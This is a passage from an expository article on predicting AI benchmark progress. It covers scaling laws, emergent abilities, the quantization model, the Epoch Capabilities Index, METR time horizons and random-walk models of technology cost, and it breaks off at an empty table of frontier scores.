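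where $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tasks so that guessing counts as zero. Across twelve benchmarks, their predictions missed by 2.0 points on average. The worst miss was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. However, they extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the computing of the fitted models, which is a much easier test than the ladder's factor of 80. Bhagia and colleagues tried a single-step formula too, and it did worse than two stages on four of their eight tasks. It probably matters more how far a forecaster extrapolates than whether the method has one stage or two.

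### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

A multiple-choice score depends on how the model ranks the right answer against particular wrong ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation one step at a time:

1. Start with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write.
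2. Convert the logarithm to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the options on offer, so that their shares add up to one.
4. Mark the question correct if the right answer has the largest share.

The wrong answers come in at the third step. In this invented example, a larger model gives the right answer five times as much probability as a smaller one did, and still gets the question wrong:

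| Model | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two options together | Right answer's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | correct |
| Larger | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 33% | wrong |

A forecaster who looked only at the loss on the right answer would see clear progress. To predict the result, they would also need to know that the model was going to assign much more probability to one wrong answer.

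Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families and twelve benchmarks, calculating for each question the correlation between training compute and the model's score at each step. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. After the third step only about 40% did, and marking answers right or wrong lowered the share further. The probability of wrong answers generally rose with compute too, perhaps because larger models are better at recognising what a plausible answer looks like. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

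They argue correctly that these fluctuations don't cancel when averaged over questions, because accuracy depends on which option the model rates most likely. Some averages are still predictable. The ladder predicted the score on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, to within a point using only the loss on right answers. The forecaster doesn't need to know which questions will change between right and wrong, as long as the relationship between loss and the share of correct answers stays stable.

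Including the wrong answers is also difficult. When Bhagia and colleagues added them to the task loss, predictions for the 7-billion-parameter model improved on four tasks, but the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to 18.3% of the actual score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a more ambitious approach, with a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends accurately.

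### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes two competing explanations for these "emergent" abilities. Some researchers hold that models gain the capacity to learn something new at a particular scale, while others hold that the jump is a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing scoring.

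The second view is easy to illustrate. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$:

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | – |
| 60% | 0.6% | +0.5 points |
| 70% | 2.8% | +2.2 points |
| 80% | 10.7% | +7.9 points |
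| 90% | 34.9% | +24.2 points |
| 100% | 100% | +65.1 points |

Accuracy per step rises by ten points from each model to the next. On a 100-question test, the first two models would probably complete no tasks or one, so an outsider with only the final scores would have no trend to extrapolate. The jump in this case is real, in that the last model is far more useful than the first, but someone who had recorded accuracy per step could have predicted the whole column.

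Zhao and colleagues found a kind of jump that finer measurement doesn't remove. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training with hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs nearly always failing and others mostly succeeding. The clusters remained when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of loss. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size might see either a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on the seeds.

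They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting its last layers to random values and training it further on a mix that included MMLU questions. Across 80 different resets, some models could produce valid multiple-choice answers and others couldn't. With a model three times the size, all of them could. This setup is artificial, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar randomness in the ordinary training of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds for each size. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never learned the pattern, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The ability appeared abruptly, at different points in training for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger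 models.

If this holds at larger scales, a developer may be able to predict the odds that a training run produces an ability, but not whether it will. The result would then be a shock in Doob's sense. The uncertainty is largest at model sizes where some runs succeed and others fail. It should be temporary for any one ability, because much smaller models reliably fail and much larger ones reliably succeed.

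### How much depends on the setup?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are much more pessimistic than the ladder study. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and plotted scores against loss on text held back from training. They checked whether the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. It did so closely on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

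The 39% may understate the share of tasks that can be predicted. The researchers count S-shaped improvement as a breakthrough because a straight line can't extrapolate it, but Bhagia and colleagues fit that shape. However, the more successful studies excluded some harder cases. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tasks on which the ladder models didn't improve steadily, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to scores at least five points above chance. A forecaster who can't choose the task should expect larger errors than those studies report.

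Lourie and colleagues also found that trends depend on details that seem minor, such as which text is used to measure validation loss. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. With the same models and task scores, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, and C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

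They then compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and three showed different trends in each. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell as scale increased in one study but improved consistently in the other, which used different models, a different question format and a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. So an outsider who combines results from several papers may create irregularities that a developer with one consistent setup would not see.

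### Equal loss, equal capability

A later paper by some of the same researchers gives more reason for optimism about predicting loss itself. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimated scaling laws from models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. With 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings, so an irregular trend among them may only reflect poor tuning.

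Even with careful tuning, extrapolation is reliable only over a limited range. The team repeated the estimate with independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it, mainly because they had different values for the loss that remains at any scale.

The paper also relies on what it calls the perplexity-capability correspondence, the claim that models with the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss) have the same capabilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". It credits this finding to *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which found that the training data determines how loss on one set of text relates to loss on another, while model size, architecture and training settings have little influence. The correspondence holds only if the training data stays the same.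 Lourie and colleagues mostly assume it, but they checked it on several easy tasks with two model designs, and both followed the same trend.

If the correspondence holds, a developer can learn that a new design will reach every capability with less compute, without knowing which capabilities come next. This helps in choosing a design, but it doesn't let the developer predict a future model's task scores from its loss, because no existing model has reached a loss that low. The correspondence probably isn't exact either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models of the same size trained on the same data could differ completely in whether they had learned a skill. Checking the correspondence on easy tasks, where even tiny models show some progress, is unlikely to reveal such exceptions.

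### Tasks that models can't do yet

Every method so far needs some sign of progress to extrapolate. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard, but works badly for tasks that AI can't do at all. His example is AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which were important by 2025, so someone who extended its trends would have missed them.

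For these tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the resources the human brain needs and how much training data is available. This gives him a rough order in which AI may learn to do tasks, with scientific reasoning earlier than many people expect and physical skills later. This approach addresses a broader question than the one in this section, since it doesn't predict the next model's score on a particular benchmark.

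His division between the two kinds of task may also be too sharp. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get a signal from models that score near zero. They make each problem easier by adding hints, for example by showing part of a worked solution, and vary the amount of help $H$ from none upwards. They then fit accuracy as an S-curve in

$$\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3,$$

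where $C$ is the logarithm of training computing or model size. The formula treats help and scale as interchangeable, at a fixed exchange rate. If a certain hint raises accuracy as much as a tenfold increase in computing, a small model with the hint shows roughly what a model with ten times the computing would do without it. Setting $H$ to zero gives the prediction for the original task.

In one test, models with at most a thousandth of the target's computing were enough to predict its 25.9% score on GSM8K to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low after adding models with up to a tenth of the target's computing. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The 21-point error reflects how poorly ordinary curves predict when they are fitted to very few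 models. In one case, a curve fitted to two models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

The GSM8K result came from the most demanding version of the method, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word the weaker model writes. It also needed repeated training runs. The average error was 3.3 points with several seeds at most sizes, but 10.2 with only one seed per size. Hints may make a seemingly sudden gain predictable on a task that people can do and AI can't, but every version of the method requires correct solutions, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

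### What better information leaves unexplained

The rise on MMLU from about 36% to 49% in the ladder study would have been hard to predict from a few earlier scores, but nearly all of it was drift for a team with the ladder. More detailed information can improve predictions further. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts task scores from a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens, where other methods use only the average loss. Its errors across 66 tasks were on average 44% smaller than those of standard S-shaped scaling laws. So "intrinsically unpredictable" is too strong a description of single-task progress, at least for large benchmarks on which small models already do better than chance.

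Outsiders rarely have this information. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it still couldn't predict some abilities.

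The predictions also apply only while the recipe stays the same. The team behind the ladder study tested its two target models before a final stage of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, can change scores substantially without changing the amount of computing used for the main training run. A developer can include a known post-training method in its small experiments, but not one it hasn't invented yet.

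Even with a fixed training recipe, results will still vary somewhat between random seeds. A developer can estimate the odds of success by training small models many times, but repeating a run at the largest scale is usually too expensive. If an ability is near the point where some runs produce it and others don't, the developer can find out whether the model will have it only by training the model.

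## Why can an average rise smoothly when its parts jump?

A developer may not know whether its next model will gain one particular ability, yet predict fairly well how many of a hundred abilities it will gain. An average over many tasks can therefore have a clear trend even if the score on each task jumps at an unpredictable time. How smooth the average is depends on whether the scores jump independently and on how researchers choose and combine the tasks.

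### A hundred tasks that each jump once

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and developers release 20 models one after another. Each task is first solved by one of the 20 models, chosen at random, and every later model also solves it. The expected gain on a single task is 5 percentage points per release, but the actual gain is 0 points at 19 of the releases and 100 points at the other.

The average over all 100 tasks has the same expected gain of 5 points per release. Its actual gains have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, compared with 22 for a single task. The level of the average is easy to forecast too:

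| After release | Expected score | Standard deviation, single task | Standard deviation, average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 43 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 75 | 43 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The average at any release is the share of tasks that have already jumped. It rises in a nearly straight line here because the jumps are spread evenly across the releases. If most of them came near the middle, the average would follow an S-curve. The average is even smoother when tasks improve gradually, along the staggered S-curves that Vance's commenters described, because many tasks are partway up their curves at each release.

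Vance's method would find almost nothing in this example. A task that jumps at one release can't jump at the next, so the correlation across tasks between successive gains is about −0.05. With 100 tasks, that is indistinguishable from zero, so her result is compatible with a very predictable average.

The example also reverts somewhat toward its expected path, because the list of tasks is fixed. If models have solved 60 tasks after ten releases, when the expected number was 50, only 40 remain for the last ten releases, and the expected gain per release falls from 5 points to 4. An index that keeps adding harder tasks may not revert this way.

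### Shared shocks don't average out

So far, a jump on one task doesn't make a jump on any other task more likely. Real tasks share models, training data and training methods, so their shocks are probably correlated. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the shock to each of $N$ tasks, and $r$ the correlation between the shocks to any two tasks at the same step. (Vance measured something else, the correlation between successive gains.) The variance of the average shock combines $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances:

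$$\frac{N s^2 + N(N-1)\,r s^2}{N^2} = s^2\left(\frac{1}{N} + r\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\right).$$

The first term shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but the second approaches $rs^2$ and stays there. If each task has shocks of 10 points, the average has shocks of the following size:

| Number of tasks | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
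| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between tasks, an average of 100 tasks is about as steady as an average of 9 independent ones, and adding more tasks can never make it steadier than an average of 10 independent ones. Averaging removes random variation specific to individual tasks, but a new training method that helps with nearly every task will still raise the index by almost its full effect. If an index of many correlated tasks is smooth, the shared shocks must also have been small compared with the drift.

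### A smooth loss made of small jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the loss of language models falls smoothly because it averages over many small jumps. In their theory, predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and training teaches the most useful ones first. The quantum in place $k$ on the list helps with a share $p_k$ of all predictions, which follows a power law:

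$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

Suppose each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions it helps with. After a model has learned the first $n$, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the combined frequency of everything it hasn't learned:

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a power law in model size with exponent $\alpha$. The jumps also get smaller. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a model needs the hundredth quantum about 1/630 as often as the first, so learning it lowers the average loss by about 1/630 as much.

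The theory works fairly well on an artificial problem designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. But the networks learned rare subtasks sooner than the theory predicts, so loss fell faster with training time, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29.

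The evidence from language models is much weaker. Across six Pythia models, average loss followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083. A seventh, larger model didn't fit the curve, and the researchers left it out of the estimate. On some individual tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at a particular model size, but more often it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because a gradual improvement could always consist of jumps too small to see.

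They also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, calculated how the model's parameters would need to change to improve each prediction, and grouped tokens that needed similar changes. The tokens in one group all continued a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. This rough agreement is only weak support for the theory, because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the method gave −1.1 on the artificial problem, where the correct value was −1.4.

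Later research has kept the idea of discrete skills but questioned how models acquire them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, and proposes alternatives, including a "Domino" model. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually build up useful internal features before suddenly mastering a task, so the output can jump without a jump inside the network. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites newer work on language models by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

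Even if the theory is correct, it explains why the loss falls smoothly, not why a benchmark average rises smoothly. The loss weights each skill by how often it helps to predict text, while a benchmark weights it by how many questions need it. Half the questions on a mathematics test could require a skill that is rare in ordinary text. Michaud and colleagues therefore expect performance on a task to improve gradually if the task needs quanta that are far apart on the list, and suddenly if it needs only one quantum or several that are close together.

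### Benchmarks that rise together

Benchmark scores depend on strongly related skills, so a model's result on one benchmark helps predict its result on another. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models.

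The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first component was close to a general score, with positive weights on all eight benchmarks. However, its weight on the truthfulness test was only 0.08, compared with 0.55 on school mathematics. Ruan and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, a single factor explained 85% of the variation on two public leaderboards, and in the other, three factors explained 82% on a broader set of tests.

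These percentages probably overstate how strongly abilities are linked among the best models at any given time. The 77 models differ enormously in size, and large models beat small ones at almost everything. Among similarly advanced models, a general factor would explain less of the variation in scores.

Still, a strong common factor means that independent jumps can't fully explain a smooth index. The common factor must itself rise fairly steadily. Growth in training compute is a possible reason. Ruan and colleagues found that within each model family, their first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9, though from only a few models per family). If developers multiply their compute by a similar factor each year, the common part of their models' scores should rise by similar amounts. But the rate depends heavily on the training recipe. A tenfold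 increase in compute raised the first component by 0.52 in Meta's Llama-2 family but by only 0.13 in its older OPT family, so a change of recipe can still cause a large shared shock.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A plain average works only if every model takes the same tests. In practice, developers stop reporting old benchmarks once scores approach 100%, and early models score near zero on new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore estimated model capability and benchmark difficulty together on one scale. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

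$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the steepness of its S-curve. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the exponent in the quantization model.) A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The capability values in the following table are from the paper, and the three benchmarks are invented, each with a slope of 4:

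| Model | Capability | Easy test ($D=1$) | Medium test ($D=2$) | Hard test ($D=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 92% | 17% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 96% | 29% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 99% | 71% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99.9% | 93% | 20% |

The easy test barely separates the newest models, and the hard test barely separates the oldest. The medium test links the other two, so the method can compare GPT-4 with GPT-5 even if nobody ran GPT-4 on the hard test or GPT-5 on the easy one.

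Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The fit has 253 free parameters, about one for every five scores. The predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are flattened to match. The team therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

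The formula explains 86% of the variance in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Within a single benchmark, it explains an average of 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. This is good for a method that gives each model one number, but a model's score on a particular test can still be far from the prediction.

Some of the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. They also mention Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which he named the second component "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined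 with weak vision and mathematics. A programming benchmark could therefore jump because a company that specialises in programming takes the lead, even if the general index hardly moves.

Epoch AI updates the index with current data and reports it on a different numerical scale. An earlier version used Epoch AI's list of 41 benchmarks, and the index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The current version rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and corrects for known errors in the questions. If a model has several results on a benchmark under different settings, the index uses the highest. This measures the upper end of what a model can do, but gives models with more test runs more chances of a lucky score.

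### How far does the stock index comparison hold?

Shared shocks affect both stock indexes and averages over AI tasks. An investor who holds many shares still loses money when the whole market falls, and an average over many tasks still moves when a change affects nearly all of them.

Unlike share prices, benchmark scores have a ceiling, so an AI index constantly needs new benchmarks. Stock indices replace companies too, but their publishers adjust the calculation so that the replacement itself doesn't move the index. Adding a benchmark to the ECI means re-estimating everything, which can change the scores of models released years earlier.

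A 10% rise in a stock index makes a fund that tracks it 10% more valuable, whether the index started at 1,000 or 5,000. A one-point gain on the ECI doesn't correspond to a fixed change in anything outside the index. Vance's comparison therefore describes how averaging hides individual surprises, but it isn't evidence that AI has a natural unit for measuring drift.

### What the index owes to its benchmarks

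Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities without using release dates, so they didn't build in the index's nearly straight upward trend over time. The trend also doesn't depend much on any small group of benchmarks. When they repeated the fit 100 times with random subsets of benchmarks, the yearly gain at the frontier mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 capability units, compared with 0.55 in the full fit. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which major developers report results than on those for which they don't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

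Random subsets can't correct for a bias that most benchmarks share. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and they have recently concentrated on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the same skills developers have worked hardest to improve. Suppose a new model gains 12 points on programming tests and 2 points on everything else. Its simple average rises by 4 points if programming tests make up 20% of the benchmarks, and by 8 points if they make up 60%.

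The weighting can be arbitrary even without such a bias. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They used whole-benchmark scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

The method also has to separate progress in models from changes in the tests. A steep benchmark turns a small gain in capability into a large gain in score, and Epoch AI expects such benchmarks to saturate quickly. If benchmark makers switched to steeper tests, scores could rise faster even if models improved no faster. The formula can correct for this, but it assumes that all benchmarks follow the same S-curve and differ only in difficulty and slope. If real benchmarks have different shapes, part of the change in the tests will look like a change in the models.

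The data don't clearly favour that S-shape either. Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the line explained 87% of the variance, compared with 86% for the S-curve. The two shapes imply different distances between models. On an S-curve with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are equal gains of one unit. On the straight line they are gains of 23, 15 and 7 points, so steady progress on the S-curve's scale looks like a slowdown on the straight line's. Combining many overlapping benchmarks reduces this problem because few models depend on a single part of one curve, but it doesn't show which scale is correct.

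### A straight line or an exponential?

The ECI has risen in roughly straight lines, which looks like steady, incremental progress. Time horizons have risen exponentially, which looks like an accelerating rush. Yet the two measures mostly describe the same progress with different vertical axes. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems complete long tasks, and found

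$$\text{time horizon in minutes} \approx e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

Equal steps in capability therefore multiply the time horizon by equal factors:

| Capability $C$ | Gain in capability | Time horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | – | 3 minutes | – | – |
| 2.0 | +0.5 | 16 minutes | +14 | +2.7 |
| 2.5 | +0.5 | 104 minutes | +88 | +2.7 |
| 3.0 | +0.5 | 658 minutes | +554 | +2.7 |

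The combined score explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. This suggests that the combined score is more useful than a typical single benchmark, although any two measures that both rise over time would be correlated. The comparison is now harder to repeat independently because Epoch AI uses METR's time horizons as an input to the index.

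METR estimated the time horizon at a 50% success rate as 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the entire gain from zero to Opus 4.5. If minutes measured capability directly, one model update would have achieved more than all previous AI research, which few people would believe. The step is about 1.3 doublings, which is large but much less strange. The estimates for such long tasks are also very uncertain.

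The exponential trend probably comes largely from the tasks. The share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen roughly in straight lines, by about 6 percentage points for each doubling of the time horizon. The tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours, so each further set of solved tasks tends to be several times as long as the last. As a task gets harder, the time people need also seems to multiply rather than grow by a fixed number of minutes. A person who solves a problem ten times faster than a beginner is better at it, but not necessarily ten times as capable in general.

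This doesn't make the logarithmic scale the correct one. For a company that pays for labour by the hour, a model that can do ten-hour tasks may be worth far more than one limited to one-hour tasks, so minutes may better reflect the model's value. That depends on whether the model handles real work as well as it handles METR's relatively tidy software tasks. A higher score on either scale is decent evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better.

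The choice of axis also affects whether one step seems to predict the next. In the table above, the gains grow from 14 to 88 to 554 minutes, which looks like momentum, but in capability units every gain is 0.5. Momentum that disappears when minutes are converted to doublings may therefore come from the choice of axis.

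## Do jumps at the frontier last, and do they predict the next one?

After an unusually large gain, the frontier may stay permanently above its earlier trend or fall back to it. The next gain may also tend to be large or small, or it may be unrelated to the last one. AI has only a few years of usable frontier data, so it helps to start with technologies that have longer records.

### A random walk for 53 technologies

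Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Most are industrial chemicals, but the set also includes transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and milk. They modelled the logarithm of each technology's cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

The drift $\mu$ is negative for an improving technology, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. For solar modules, $\mu$ was −0.10 and $K$ was 0.15, so costs fell by about 10% in a typical year, but it was not unusual for them to rise. Earlier researchers usually fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost, which treats every shock as temporary.

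Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available by then. At each date, they estimated the drift by averaging the last five yearly changes, then extended it from the latest cost. They repeated this for every possible starting year, forecasting up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

They also worked out how large the errors should be if the model is correct. For a drift estimated from $m$ yearly changes and a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance of one year's shock, is

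$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ inside the bracket comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock that never goes away, so the shocks' variances add up. This term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of $m$ changes, so its error has variance $K^2/m$. The forecast adds the same error every year, so after $\tau$ years the error is $\tau$ times as large and its variance is $\tau^2$ times as large.

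The fraction in front corrects for estimating $K$ from the same few changes. If those years happened to be calm, the estimate is too low and the later errors look huge by comparison. With five changes the correction doubles the expected squared error, and with 16 it adds only 15%. Here is what the formula gives:

| Years ahead | Future shocks, $\tau$ | Drift error, $\tau^2/5$ | Typical error with $m=5$ | Typical error with $m=16$ |
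|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The last two columns give the square root of the full formula, in units of one year's estimated shock. Future shocks cause most of the error at short horizons, and the drift causes most of it from $\tau = m$ onwards.

### How well did the model fit?

The forecast errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, which is good evidence that most shocks to technology costs last. The random walk also forecast more accurately on average than a fitted line, especially at short horizons. But most of the series were too short for a formal test of whether shocks are permanent.

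The errors were also too large. Their squares were about twice what the formula predicts, far outside the range that chance would explain. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each shock carry over into the following year:

$$n_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1},$$

where the $v_t$ are independent. They found that $\theta = 0.63$ matched the errors well from one to 20 years ahead. With this value, a surprise of 10 points in one year brings another 6.3 points in the next, and costs then stay 16.3 points off their earlier path. The correlation between neighbouring changes is $\theta/(1+\theta^2)$, or about 0.45. This is fairly strong momentum.

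The real momentum may be weaker than this. When Farmer and Lafond estimated $\theta$ directly from each technology's yearly changes and averaged the results, they got 0.25, which implies a correlation of 0.24. Their tests reject this lower value because it predicts errors that are too small. But they chose 0.63 to match the errors, so it may be compensating for other faults in the model, such as ignoring occasional changes in a technology's drift.

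Even the lower value may be partly an artefact of averaging. Many of the costs are yearly averages, and Farmer and Lafond note that averaging can itself create correlation. For a random walk that moves continuously, neighbouring changes in the yearly averages have a correlation of about 0.25, even if every shock is independent.

When Farmer and Lafond adjusted their forecasts for momentum, the errors shrank by only a few percent, even one year ahead. The adjustment mainly gave a more realistic estimate of how large the errors could be.

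The choice of technologies probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the complete record to exclude 13 technologies without a statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would keep improving.

### Faster improvement came with larger surprises

Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted the line

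$$K = 0.02 - 0.76\mu,$$

which explains 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year would have yearly shocks of about 0.06, while one that falls by 0.50 a year would have shocks of about 0.40.

They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. One possible explanation is that investors face a trade-off between risk and return. Another is that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. If the pattern carries over to AI, faster progress would bring larger forecast errors in both directions.

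### Would knowing the cause help?

A random walk uses nothing but past costs. Forecasters might hope to do better by including whatever drives the improvement. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tried this with 51 products, using Wright's law, according to which cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. They related the yearly change in log cost to the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production, $X$. The expected squared error is then proportional to

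$$\tau + \frac{(\text{sum of future } X)^2}{\text{sum of past } X^2}.$$

If production grows at a constant rate $r$, the fraction becomes $(\tau r)^2/(m r^2) = \tau^2/m$, the same as in the model that uses only time. Cumulative production did grow quite smoothly for most products, so the two methods performed about equally well, even though Lafond and colleagues used the true future production figures in the forecasts based on production. For AI, training compute could play the role of production. By the same argument, as long as compute grows steadily, knowing it adds little to a forecast based on time alone. Knowing compute would help most if its growth suddenly slowed.

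### The frontier from June 2024 to June 2026

Epoch AI has published a table of ECI scores that can be used to find the frontier at the end of each quarter. Quarters are a better unit than releases here because new leaders arrived at irregular intervals. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and the next 17 leaders held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

| Quarter ending | Leading model | ECI | Step |
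|---|---|---|---|
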